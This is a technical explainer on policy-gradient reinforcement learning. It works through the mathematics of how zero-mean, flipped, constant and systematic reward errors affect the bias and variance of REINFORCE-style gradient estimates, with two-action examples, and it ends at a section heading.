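# Why zero-mean reward noise leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, and what it costs

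## Policy-gradient estimates and reward noise

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts, a grader scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Policy-gradient methods do this by estimating which small change to the agent's parameters would raise its average score fastest. They date from work on small neural networks in the 1980s and early 1990s, and are now used to train language models to solve mathematics problems and write code.

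The scores are rarely exact. A human rater might give an essay 71 on Monday but 66 on Thursday, and a checking program might reject a correct answer because of a stray full stop. Only some of these errors cancel out over many gradings, and they affect policy-gradient training very differently from those that don't. Errors that cancel out leave the average update the same as exact scores would give, but they make individual updates more erratic.

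### The REINFORCE estimator

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that it picks action $a$ in situation, or state, $s$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, of which a toy problem may have one and a language model billions. A rollout is one run of the policy from start to finish together with the reward it earns. For a language model that usually means one response to one prompt, with a single reward at the end. The return $R(\tau)$ is the total true reward along a rollout $\tau$, and training tries to raise its average, the expected return:

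$$U(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla U(\theta)$ lists the slope of $U$ with respect to each parameter and points in the direction in which $U$ increases fastest. Computing it exactly is impractical in all but small problems, because it requires averaging over every rollout the policy might produce. The algorithm instead computes an estimate $\hat g$ from a sample of rollouts and takes the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \hat g$, where the learning rate $\alpha$ scales the step.

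The estimate rests on the score function, the gradient of the log-probability of the action that the policy sampled:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

It gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable. For a rollout of several steps, add up the scores of the steps and call the sum $S(\tau)$. Under the policy's own probabilities the score averages to zero, a fact on which nearly everything else depends. The REINFORCE estimator multiplies each rollout's score by its return and averages over a batch of $K$ rollouts:

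$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} S(\tau_k)\, R(\tau_k)$$

A rollout with a high return moves the parameters strongly towards making that rollout more likely, while one with a return of zero does not move them. The method does not depend on how the grader computes its score.

Williams (1992) introduced the REINFORCE estimator in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The name is an acronym for his update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a reference number, and the characteristic eligibility is the score. Williams proved that, with one common learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward. His set-up already included random rewards, since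 it allowed for chance in the input, the agent's output, and the reward for a given input and output.

The theorem concerns only the reward that the learner receives. REINFORCE performs gradient ascent on the average of that reward, whatever it measures. Whether this also increases the average *true* reward depends on the errors in the received reward.

### Bias, variance and baselines

An estimated gradient is a random vector, and another batch of rollouts would give a different one. Its bias is the gap between its long-run average and the true gradient, $\mathbb{E}[\hat g] - \nabla U$. An unbiased estimator has a gap of zero. Its variance measures the scatter around its own average; for a vector, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, add up the variances of the coordinates, which gives the average squared distance between $\hat g$ and its mean. The two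 quantities together account for the whole expected squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - \nabla U\|^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\hat g) + \|\mathbb{E}[\hat g] - \nabla U\|^2$$

Averaging over more independent rollouts shrinks the first term in proportion to $1/K$ but leaves the second unchanged. A larger batch can therefore restore precision lost to reward errors, but it cannot correct an average that those errors have shifted.

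An unbiased gradient estimate can be inaccurate even when the rewards are free of noise. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, by Roberts and Tedrake, shows this for weight perturbation, a method that changes all $N$ parameters at random and then updates them according to the resulting change in cost. With Gaussian perturbations, it is a special case of REINFORCE. Its average update points in exactly the right direction. In a single update, though, the expected squared length of the component along the gradient is only $3/(N-1)$ times that of the component perpendicular to it, or about 0.3 per cent for a thousand parameters. Reward noise therefore adds to a variance that may already be large, and how much harm it does depends on the size of that variance.

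The usual way to reduce the variance is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the return $R(\tau)$ before multiplying by the score. Williams allowed any baseline that does not depend on the sampled action, and a running average of past rewards is a common choice. The score averages to zero, so a constant multiple of it does too, and subtracting the baseline does not change the expected gradient. The difference $R(\tau) - b$ is called the advantage of the rollout.

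### A two-action example

All of this already happens in a problem with two actions and one parameter. The good action earns a true reward of 1 and the bad action earns 0. A single adjustable number, the logit $\theta$, sets the probability of the good action:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

At $\theta = 0$ the policy picks the two actions with equal probability, and a larger $\theta$ makes the good action more likely. Williams studied this policy under the name Bernoulli-logistic unit. The policy's score is $1 - p$ when it picks the good action and $-p$ when it picks the bad one. The expected return is $U = p$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$.

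At $p = 0.5$ the score is therefore +0.5 or −0.5, and the true gradient is 0.25. An estimate from one rollout is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if the policy picks the good action and −0.5 × 0 = 0 if it picks the bad one. Each outcome has probability one half, so the estimates average 0.25 in expectation, although each one is off by 0.25.

The example also shows what a baseline is for. Adding 10 to both rewards, making them 11 and 10, leaves the true gradient at 0.25, but the single-rollout estimates become 5.5 and −5, so half of all updates push hard towards the bad action. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying each advantage by its score gives 0.25, so the estimate is exact every time. That exactness is specific to this example, but Williams observed more generally that, for a two-valued unit with exact rewards, any baseline between the two rewards makes every step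 go towards the better action.

With more than two actions, each action gets its own logit, and the policy picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) analyses this policy for bandits, which are one-step decision problems with several actions, or arms, whose average rewards are unknown. Each observed reward is a random draw around its arm's average. With two arms, only the difference between the logits matters, so the policy reduces to the single-$\theta$ case above, up to a factor of two in the learning rate.

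### Four kinds of reward error

The observed reward is $\hat r = r + \varepsilon$, where $r$ is the true reward and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The result that errors cancel in the expected policy gradient requires $\varepsilon$ to average zero *given the states and actions in the rollout*, that is, over repeated gradings of the same behaviour. An error that cancels only across different answers does not meet this condition.

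Fresh additive noise is the benign case. The essay marker with the Monday and Thursday marks produces this kind of noise, provided the marks scatter evenly around the right one and each reading is a new draw. Timor and colleagues also assume it, with an independent error at every step that has mean zero and finite variance and is unrelated to what the agent has done so far. In the two-action example, the good action might earn a reward of 1.8 one time and 0.3 the next, but its rewards average 1 over many tries.

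A pass/fail grader cannot make errors like that. If the right verdict is 1, a mistake can only lower it, and if the right verdict is 0, a mistake can only raise it. Imagine a tired examiner who ticks the wrong box on one script in five, at random. Correct scripts then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the error averages −0.2 for the first group and +0.2 for the second. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. When these rates are the same for every answer of a given correctness, the average verdict is

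$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r] = \text{FPR} + J r, \qquad J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

$J$ is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for an uninformative one. For the tired examiner it is 0.6, so the gap between good and bad answers has shrunk from 1 to 0.6 but still has the right sign. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues (2026) treat $J$ as the signal left for learning. The learner slows down if $J$ is positive but below 1, drifts if it is zero, and learns the wrong thing if it is negative. Random flips therefore resemble zero-mean noise but are not an instance of it.

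Some grading errors recur every time the same answer is graded. If an answer key has a misprint, for example, every pupil who answers that question correctly loses the mark. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four widely used programs for checking mathematics answers and found many such errors. An expression would pass, but the same expression followed by a full stop would fail. One program had a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, and none below that. Rerunning the check gives the same verdict. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) separates two sources of such errors, wrong reference answers in the data and faulty comparisons by the checker, which need different repairs.

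Fixed errors can look like zero-mean noise to someone who surveys many answers at once. Suppose that in the two-action example each action's error is drawn once from a symmetric distribution with mean zero and then never changes. If the good action draws −0.6 and the bad action +0.7, their rewards become 0.4 and 0.7, and at $p = 0.5$ the expected update is 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −0.075. The policy then learns to prefer the bad action, and more rollouts only make this more certain.

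Finally, the error may depend on the style of the answer, as when a teacher gives extra marks for neat handwriting. Unlike a single misprint, this kind of flaw affects many answers, so a policy can learn the style that triggers it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately built graders with such flaws. One accepted any response that contained a chosen keyword, and another rejected correct answers written in English. They call an error random if, given the true reward, it is independent of the question and the response, and systematic if it is a function of them. By this definition, the misprint and the handwriting bonus are both systematic, while the examiner's slips are random even though their mean is not zero. The false-positive and false-negative rates stay constant during training if the errors are random, but systematic errors make them shift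 as the policy's responses change, so a rate measured beforehand may soon be out of date.

### The claim and the evidence on it

Most recent experiments on language models use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the final answer with a reference or runs the code against tests. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced the standard algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and gives each one the advantage $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) points out that equal expected rewards need not yield equal expected advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation is a nonlinear operation.

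The claim to examine is about the plainer REINFORCE estimator. Let the observed return be $R(\tau) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and satisfies $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid \tau] = 0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_{\text{noisy}}] = \nabla U(\theta)$$

and the noise appears only as additional variance, which falls as the number of rollouts grows. Timor and colleagues state a version with separate noise at every step of an episode.

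A proof can show that zero-mean noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but not how much the added variance harms training in practice. Convergence theorems and regret bounds (regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action) put upper limits on that harm, but the limits may be far from what happens in a typical run. Experiments that deliberately corrupt rewards give a better estimate, because the experimenter still has the clean reward for comparison. But the experimenter also chooses the errors, which may differ from a real grader's. Plesner and colleagues, for example, redraw the errors each time a prompt is encountered, and they state that this does not model a grader's persistent blind spots.

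Audits of working graders have the opposite gap. Xin, for example, collected 307,420 verdicts but trained no model on them. A few studies combine an audit with training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, located the false positives of an existing set of unit tests task by task, then checked what they rewarded during training. The experiments also cover fewer model families than the number of papers suggests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of grader error, of which 46 trained a policy, and 44 of those 46 used a model from the Qwen family.

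## The proof that the expected gradient does not change

The policy's score depends on the action and $\theta$, but not on the grader. If one action is graded repeatedly, the score therefore stays fixed while the error varies around zero, so their product averages to zero. The proof applies this to every action the policy might take.

### One decision

Suppose the policy draws an action $a$ and the grader returns $\hat r = r(a) + \varepsilon$. Write $S(a) = \nabla \log \pi(a)$ for the score, so the estimate from one rollout is $\hat g = S(a)\,\hat r$. Hold the action fixed and average over the noise:

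$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g \mid a] = S(a)\, r(a) + S(a)\, \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid a] = S(a)\, r(a)$$

The second equality uses the assumption that the error averages zero for this particular action. Next, average over the actions that the policy might have drawn:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \sum_a \pi(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a)\, r(a) = \sum_a \nabla \pi(a)\, r(a) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) = \nabla U$$

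The first step requires the action to come from the current policy, not an older copy. The second uses the chain rule, $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, which needs probabilities that are positive and differentiable. The third takes the gradient outside the sum, which is valid when there are finitely many actions and the true rewards do not depend on $\theta$. Averaging $K$ such estimates does not change the mean.

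Mei and colleagues prove the same result for bandits differently. They estimate a reward for every arm by dividing the played arm's reward by its probability and setting the others to zero. Each estimate averages to the arm's true mean. For example, an arm that the policy plays a quarter of the time gets four times its reward when played and zero otherwise. The gradient estimate is linear in these reward estimates, so it averages to the true gradient. Both proofs depend on this linearity, and an algorithm that transforms the reward nonlinearly before using it loses the guarantee.

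In the two-action example, let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average observed rewards of the good and the bad action. The scores are $1-p$ and $-p$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = p(1-p)\,m_1 - (1-p)\,p\,m_0 = p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$$

*Rate or Fate?* derives the corresponding expression for a language model that gives either good or bad answers. The rewards affect the expected gradient only through the difference between the average reward for good answers and the average reward for bad ones. Zero-mean noise leaves these averages at 1 and 0, so at $p = 0.5$ the expected gradient is still 0.25.

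Suppose the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The good action then earns 2 or 0, which gives gradient estimates of 1 and 0. The bad action earns 1 or −1, which gives estimates of −0.5 and +0.5. These four estimates are equally likely and average 0.25, the same as with exact rewards. But one of them is negative, so a quarter of single-rollout updates now make the good action less likely, which never happened with exact rewards.

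### Episodes of several steps

In an episode of $H$ steps each action has its own score, $w_t = \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, and each step its own reward error $\varepsilon_t$. Timor and colleagues multiply each score by the rewards from that step onwards, since an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. They also use a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The noise contributes the following to the estimate from one rollout:

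$$\delta = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \; \sum_{t'=t}^{H-1} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, w_t\, \varepsilon_{t'}$$

Given the whole sequence of states and actions $\tau$, all the scores are fixed. If each error averages zero given $\tau$, then so does $\delta$, and the noisy estimate has the same mean as the clean one. This is the unbiasedness part of their Theorem 2, which also bounds the added variance by a term that falls as $1/K$.

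The theorem assumes noise that is independent of the states and actions up to its own step, but the proof conditions on the later steps as well. These requirements differ if the agent can see its score. A lucky mark at step 3 may change what the agent does at step 4, and anyone who knows what it did at step 4 can then infer something about the error at step 3. Fortunately the conclusion survives on the weaker assumption. Each error in $\delta$ multiplies only scores from its own step or earlier, so it is enough to condition on the history up to that step:

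$$\mathbb{E}[w_t\, \varepsilon_{t'}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\; \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{t'} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_{t'}, a_{t'}]\,\big] = 0 \qquad (t \le t')$$

The version of REINFORCE that multiplies every score by the total return also contains products of later scores and earlier reward errors. These products average zero, this time because an action's score averages zero given everything that happened before the action.

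The theorem's statement has a second problem, unrelated to noise. It equates the estimator's mean with the gradient of the discounted return, but that gradient weights the contribution of step $t$ by an additional factor $\gamma^t$, which the estimator omits. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that without this factor the expected update need not be the gradient of any function. In one of their examples $\gamma = 0$, so only the first reward should count, and the discounted return is $2p - 1$. The first state correctly contributes $2p(1-p)$ to the expected update, but a later state, whose weight should be zero, contributes $-4p(1-p)$. The total is negative, so $p$ falls towards zero and the policy approaches the worst possible return, even though every update is exact.

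The equality in Theorem 2 therefore holds for one-step episodes, and for longer ones once the factor $\gamma^t$ is restored. The noise cancels in expectation with or without this factor, because the noisy and clean estimators have the same mean under either weighting.

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) contains an earlier unbiasedness result that handles discounting without weighting the rewards. Its algorithm estimates the return by summing undiscounted rewards and stopping after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The episode reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected sum equals the expected discounted return. Zero-mean noise that is independent of the state transitions does not change this expectation.

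### Which assumptions the result needs

Timor and colleagues assume independent, identically distributed errors, which simplifies the variance calculation, but the expected gradient stays the same under much weaker assumptions. For example, the noise may be larger for some actions than for others. Suppose the good action's reward carries an error of +3 or −3, equally likely, and the bad action's carries none. At $p = 0.5$, the gradient estimate is 2 or −1 after the good action and 0 after the bad one, so the average is still 0.25.

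The noise also does not need to be Gaussian, or even symmetric. For example, an error that is +9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise averages zero. With this error, the good action earns 10 or 0, and its estimate averages 0.5. The bad action earns 9 or −1, and its estimate averages 0. The overall mean is again 0.25. The errors of different rollouts may also be related, as when a marker is generous for one whole batch and harsh for the next, provided the marker's mood is unrelated to the answers in the batch. The noise must have a mean, though. Cauchy noise is symmetric around zero, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, so the proof fails at the first line.

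The proof requires the error to average zero given the states and actions; a zero average over all responses is not enough. Suppose that the grader always subtracts 0.8 from the good action's reward and adds 0.8 to the bad one's. At $p = 0.5$, the error averages zero over all responses, but the observed rewards are 0.2 for the good action and 0.8 for the bad one, and the expected gradient is −0.15. The overall average error also depends on the policy. With the same grader and $p = 0.9$, it would be −0.64.

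The gradient estimate is unbiased exactly when $\mathbb{E}[S\,\varepsilon] = 0$, meaning that the error is uncorrelated with the score. An error that averages zero for every action satisfies this condition. So does an error with the same nonzero average for every action, because the score itself averages zero.

### A constant error

Imagine a grader who gives every response 0.3 too much. The error's average is no longer zero, but it is the same constant $c$ for every action, and it contributes

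$$\mathbb{E}[S(a)\,c] = c \sum_a \pi(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = c\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so raising some of them lowers others, and adding the same bonus to every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In the example, the observed rewards are 1.3 and 0.3, their difference is still 1, and the expected gradient is still 0.25. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses the same short proof to show that subtracting a baseline causes no bias.

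The constant may differ between prompts, because the policy chooses among answers to a given prompt and does not choose the prompt. A grader can mark every geometry answer down by one fixed amount and every algebra answer up by another without changing the expected gradient. In multi-step episodes, a bonus of 0.1 per step adds a constant if every episode has the same length. But if the agent can prolong the episode, the total bonus depends on its actions, and the expected update will favour longer episodes.

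Suppose a policy has a separate logit for each action. If $b(a)$ is the average error for action $a$ and $\bar b$ is its average under the policy, the errors change the expected gradient for that action's logit by $\pi(a)\,(b(a) - \bar b)$. This is zero for every action only when all the $b(a)$ are equal. If the policy shares parameters between actions, the expected gradient can also stay unchanged when the $b(a)$ differ, but only by coincidence.

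*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) shows that a constant error in the advantage adds a variance term that grows with the square of the error.

### Errors that depend on the action

Any reward error splits into its average for the given state and action, $b(s,a)$, and a remainder that averages zero. The remainder drops out by the proof above, so only $b$ can bias the gradient. Proposition 2 of Timor and colleagues gives the size of the bias. Let $B(\theta)$ be the expected total of $b$ over a rollout (discounted, if the returns are). Then

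$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \nabla U(\theta) + \nabla B(\theta)$$

This follows because REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the average received reward, which is now $U + B$. For discounted episodes of more than one step, the formula needs the same factor $\gamma^t$ as Theorem 2. The formula assumes that $b$ is a fixed function. If the grader changes with $\theta$, the estimator still adds $\mathbb{E}[S\,b]$, but this is no longer the full gradient of $B$.

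Suppose the grader adds a bonus of 0.4 to the bad action because of its style. Then $B = 0.4(1-p)$, whose slope at $p = 0.5$ is −0.1, and the expected gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.15. A bonus above 1 would exceed the true difference in reward between the actions and make the gradient negative.

More rollouts reduce the variance of the estimate but not its bias. With the bonus of 0.4, a single-rollout estimate is 0.5 or −0.2, so its variance is 0.1225. The expected squared error of a batch of $K$ rollouts is that variance divided by $K$, plus the squared bias of 0.01. This is about 0.0112 for 100 rollouts and 0.0100 for 10,000, so a hundred times as much data reduces the error by only about a tenth.

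### Random flips and the factor J

Random mistakes by a pass/fail grader also have an average that depends on the action, but in a special way. The average verdict is $\text{FPR} + J r$, provided, as Gupta and Joshi point out, that the mistakes depend on nothing but whether the answer is right. The term FPR is a constant and drops out of the expected gradient. What remains is $J$ times the true reward, so

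$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = J\, \nabla U(\theta)$$

The tired examiner flips 20 per cent of verdicts in each direction, so $J = 0.6$. At $p = 0.5$ the estimate is +0.5 with probability 0.4 (a good action that passes), −0.5 with probability 0.1 (a bad action that passes) and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, which is 0.6 times the noise-free mean of 0.25.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that this factor is exact for a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which introduces a second factor.

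The style bonus of 0.4 also gave 0.15, but this agreement depends on there being only two actions. With three actions whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and a policy that picks them equally often, the true gradient for the three logits is (0.22, −0.11, −0.11). Flipping 20 per cent of rewards shrinks it to (0.13, −0.07, −0.07) without changing its direction. A bonus of 0.8 for the third action changes it to (0.13, −0.20, +0.07), so training now raises the third action's logit and lowers the second's, although both actions have a true reward of 0.

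Flips preserve the direction of the expected gradient summed over prompts only if $J$ is the same for every prompt. El Mansouri and colleagues allow the error rates to vary between prompts. The expected gradient for each prompt then keeps its direction, but a prompt with $J = 0.9$ gets nine times the weight of one with $J = 0.1$. The sum can therefore point in a different direction, which matters when an update that helps on one prompt hurts on another.

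Even a uniform $J$ is not always equivalent to a lower learning rate. Training of language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and flips weaken the reward without weakening the penalty. Suppose the two-action policy starts at $p = 0.5$ and maximises expected reward minus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from that start, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. With exact rewards or zero-mean noise, the optimum is at $\theta = 1$, or $p = 0.73$. With $J = 0.6$ it is at $\theta = 0.6$, or $p = 0.65$, and further training does not close the gap. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO with a fixed penalty.

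Someone who knows the error rates can undo the scaling by replacing the observed verdict with

$$\frac{\hat r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the 20 per cent flips, a pass becomes 1.33 and a fail becomes −0.33. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0. The corrected rewards therefore have zero-mean noise, and the expected gradient returns to 0.25. The noise distribution is lopsided, but the proof allows that. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) brought this method into reinforcement learning from work on mislabelled training data, and extended it to rewards with more than two levels.

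For plain REINFORCE, the formula is equivalent to using the false-positive rate (FPR) as the baseline and $\alpha/J$ as the learning rate. A wrong estimate of the FPR therefore shifts all rewards by a constant, which is harmless, and a wrong estimate of $J$ only makes the steps too long or too short, unless it has the wrong sign. El Mansouri and colleagues bounded the error in estimating $J$ from graded examples whose correctness is known. With 747 right and 747 wrong answers, the bound on the relative error was about 23.5 per cent for one reward model and 18.4 per cent for another, at 95 per cent confidence.

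### One update and a whole training run

These results describe the average of one update at a fixed $\theta$. A training run applies thousands of updates in sequence, each starting from the $\theta$ that the previous updates produced. The average return after a noisy step also generally differs from the return after an average step, because the return is a curved function of $\theta$.

With a large learning rate, the difference shows after a single step. Suppose the two-action policy starts at $\theta = 0$ with $\alpha = 4$. Exact rewards move $\theta$ to 2 or leave it at 0, and the probability of the good action after the step averages 0.69. With the noise of +1 or −1, $\theta$ ends at 4, 2, 0 or −2, and the average is 0.62. The mean step is 1 in both cases, but the next gradient depends on which value $\theta$ reached.

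An unbiased gradient does not guarantee that training reaches a good policy. Standard theory shows that the expected gradient shrinks towards zero if the gradient estimates have bounded variance and the learning rate decays suitably, but Mei and colleagues call this an extremely weak guarantee for bandits. Any policy that always picks the same arm has a zero gradient, even if that arm is the worst one.

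*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the average update is correct but some runs still fail. The example uses the same two actions, with exact rewards of 1 and 0, but trains with the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy. For a baseline $b$, the update to $\theta$, before multiplying by the learning rate, is $(1-b)/p$ after the good action and $b/(1-p)$ after the bad one. The expected update is therefore 1 for every $p$ and $b$.

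With $b = -1$, however, the policy becomes more likely to repeat whichever action it has just taken. Subtracting a baseline of −1 is the same as adding 1 to every reward, so a grader who scores every action one point too high would have this effect. At three increasing learning rates, 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs settled on the bad action (100 runs of 200 steps at each rate). Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 makes both updates positive and avoids the problem.

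Differences in variance do not fully explain such failures. On a bandit with three arms worth 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the variance-minimising value, so both had the same gradient variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm, while some with the lower one got stuck on the second best. The two-action failure is specific to the natural gradient, whose updates can grow without limit as the policy becomes more certain. Plain policy-gradient updates have bounded variance on that problem, and Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for them.

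## How much variance the noise adds and how many samples it costs

Zero-mean noise doesn't change the average update, so it can harm a single update only by adding variance. For one-step problems, the added variance has an exact formula. Comparing it with the variance under exact rewards shows how many extra rollouts would offset the noise.

### One-step problems

A gradient estimate varies because the policy samples different actions and because the grader gives different rewards for the same action. The law of total variance separates these two sources. Conditional on the action $a$, it reads

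$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g \mid a]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat g \mid a)\big]$$

For a fixed action the noise averages out, and the mean estimate is $S(a)\,r(a)$, which is what exact rewards would give. The first term is therefore the clean variance $V_0$. In the second term only $\varepsilon$ varies, and the score multiplies it, so the variance for that action is $\sigma^2 \|S(a)\|^2$. Averaging over the actions, and then over $K$ independent rollouts, gives

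$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{V_0 + \sigma^2 F}{K}, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\,\|S(a)\|^2$$

$F$ is the mean squared length of the score. If the noise is larger for some actions than for others, the average of $\sigma^2(a)\,\|S(a)\|^2$ replaces $\sigma^2 F$. Unlikely actions have long scores, so noise on them adds more variance. In the two-action example at $p = 0.9$, the score is 0.1 for the good action and −0.9 for the bad one, so the same noise adds 81 times as much variance each time it falls on the bad action. The policy picks the bad action only one time in ten, so overall the noise on it adds 9 times as much variance as the noise on the good action.

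The effective sample size is the number of noise-free rollouts that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = K\,\frac{V_0}{V_0 + \sigma^2 F}$$

At $p = 0.5$, exact rewards give estimates of 0.5 or 0, so $V_0 = 0.0625$. The score is +0.5 or −0.5, so $F = 0.25$. Noise of +1 or −1 has $\sigma = 1$, so it adds $\sigma^2 F = 0.25$, and the total variance of a single-rollout estimate is 0.3125. The four equally likely estimates from before (1, 0, −0.5 and 0.5) have this same variance. Because this is five times $V_0$, matching the variance of a clean batch takes five times as many noisy rollouts, such as 100 instead of 20.

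The number of extra samples needed falls quickly as the noise shrinks, because the formula contains $\sigma^2$. The factor is 2 when $\sigma = 0.5$ and only 1.04 when $\sigma = 0.1$. The factor also depends on $p$, so it changes as the policy learns.

### Longer episodes

For episodes with a reward error at every step, Timor and colleagues collect the scores that each error multiplies into one vector:

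$$v_{t'} = \sum_{t=0}^{t'} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, w_t$$

The errors are independent, so their contributions to the variance add up, and the noise variance of a one-rollout estimate is exactly $\sigma^2 \sum_{t'} \mathbb{E}\,\|v_{t'}\|^2$. The theorem replaces this sum with a simpler upper bound:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) \le \mathrm{Var}(\hat g)_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad W^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_t \|w_t\|^2\Big]$$

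Each simplification makes the bound larger. The triangle inequality bounds the sum of an episode's scores as if they all pointed in the same direction. The proof then replaces every score's length with the maximum length and extends the discounted sum from $t'+1$ steps to infinitely many.

The first simplification loses the most in long episodes. Each score averages zero given everything that happened before its action, so scores from different steps are uncorrelated, and the squared length of their sum is on average just the sum of their squared lengths. If every step has the same $F$, this gives

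$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v_{t'}\|^2 = F\,\frac{1-\gamma^{2(t'+1)}}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Suppose an episode consists of 100 two-action choices at $p = 0.5$, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 1$. Every score then has length 0.5, so using the maximum score length does not loosen the bound. The exact noise variance of a single-rollout estimate is about 720, but the bound is 250,000, nearly 350 times as large. For a single step with the same $\gamma$, the bound is 10,000 times the exact variance. The bound is therefore too loose to use for choosing a batch size.

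Language models usually receive one reward at the end of a response, so a single error multiplies the sum of the scores of all the tokens (the word fragments the model generates one by one). Without discounting, the noise variance is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the tokens' mean squared score lengths. If those mean squared lengths stay the same, doubling the number of tokens doubles the noise variance.

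### What a baseline can remove

Subtracting a baseline $b$ changes the reward from $r + \varepsilon$ to $r - b + \varepsilon$. This can lower the clean variance $V_0$, but it doesn't change the noise term $\sigma^2 F$, which does not depend on $b$. In the two-action example at $p = 0.5$, a baseline of 0.5 makes every clean estimate exactly 0.25, so the clean variance falls to zero. The total variance drops from 0.3125 to the 0.25 contributed by the noise, which reduces the rollouts needed for a given precision by only a fifth.

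The effective sample size is now zero, because one exact rollout would give the gradient exactly and no finite number of noisy rollouts can match that. Yet the noisy estimate has become more precise, so a low effective sample size can result from a good baseline as well as from a bad grader.

For two actions, the best constant baseline weights each action's average reward by the probability of the *other* action. Peter Dayan derived this rule in 1990, and Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recovered it as a special case of their analysis. At $p = 0.9$ it gives 0.1, far from the average reward of 0.9. With exact rewards, the average reward is a poor baseline here because it produces a variance of 0.0576, compared with 0.0009 for no baseline. Noise with $\sigma = 1$ adds 0.09 to both, giving totals of 0.1476 and 0.0909. The 64-fold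 difference shrinks to a factor of 1.6, so the choice of baseline matters less in noisy problems.

Roberts and Tedrake found the same limit for weight perturbation. Let $C$ be the cost at the current parameters, $s$ the standard deviation of the random changes and $N$ the number of parameters. The ratio of the squared update along the gradient to the squared update perpendicular to it is

$$\frac{\varphi + 3}{(N-1)(\varphi + 1)}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{(C-b)^2 + \sigma^2}{s^2\,\|\nabla C\|^2}$$

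The baseline's squared error and the noise variance add together, and setting $b = C$ removes only the baseline error. As the noise grows, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from $3/(N-1)$ to $1/(N-1)$, the value for steps in random directions. The ratio understates the damage because it counts a step along the gradient as signal even if the step goes the wrong way. Larger random changes reduce $\varphi$, but changes that are too large sample the cost too far away to reflect the local slope. On a two-parameter test function, the best change size grew with the noise.

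*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how a baseline affects an estimator designed for language models. The baseline lowered the gradient variance at every number of rollouts, but the difference nearly disappeared with many rollouts.

### Differences between prompts

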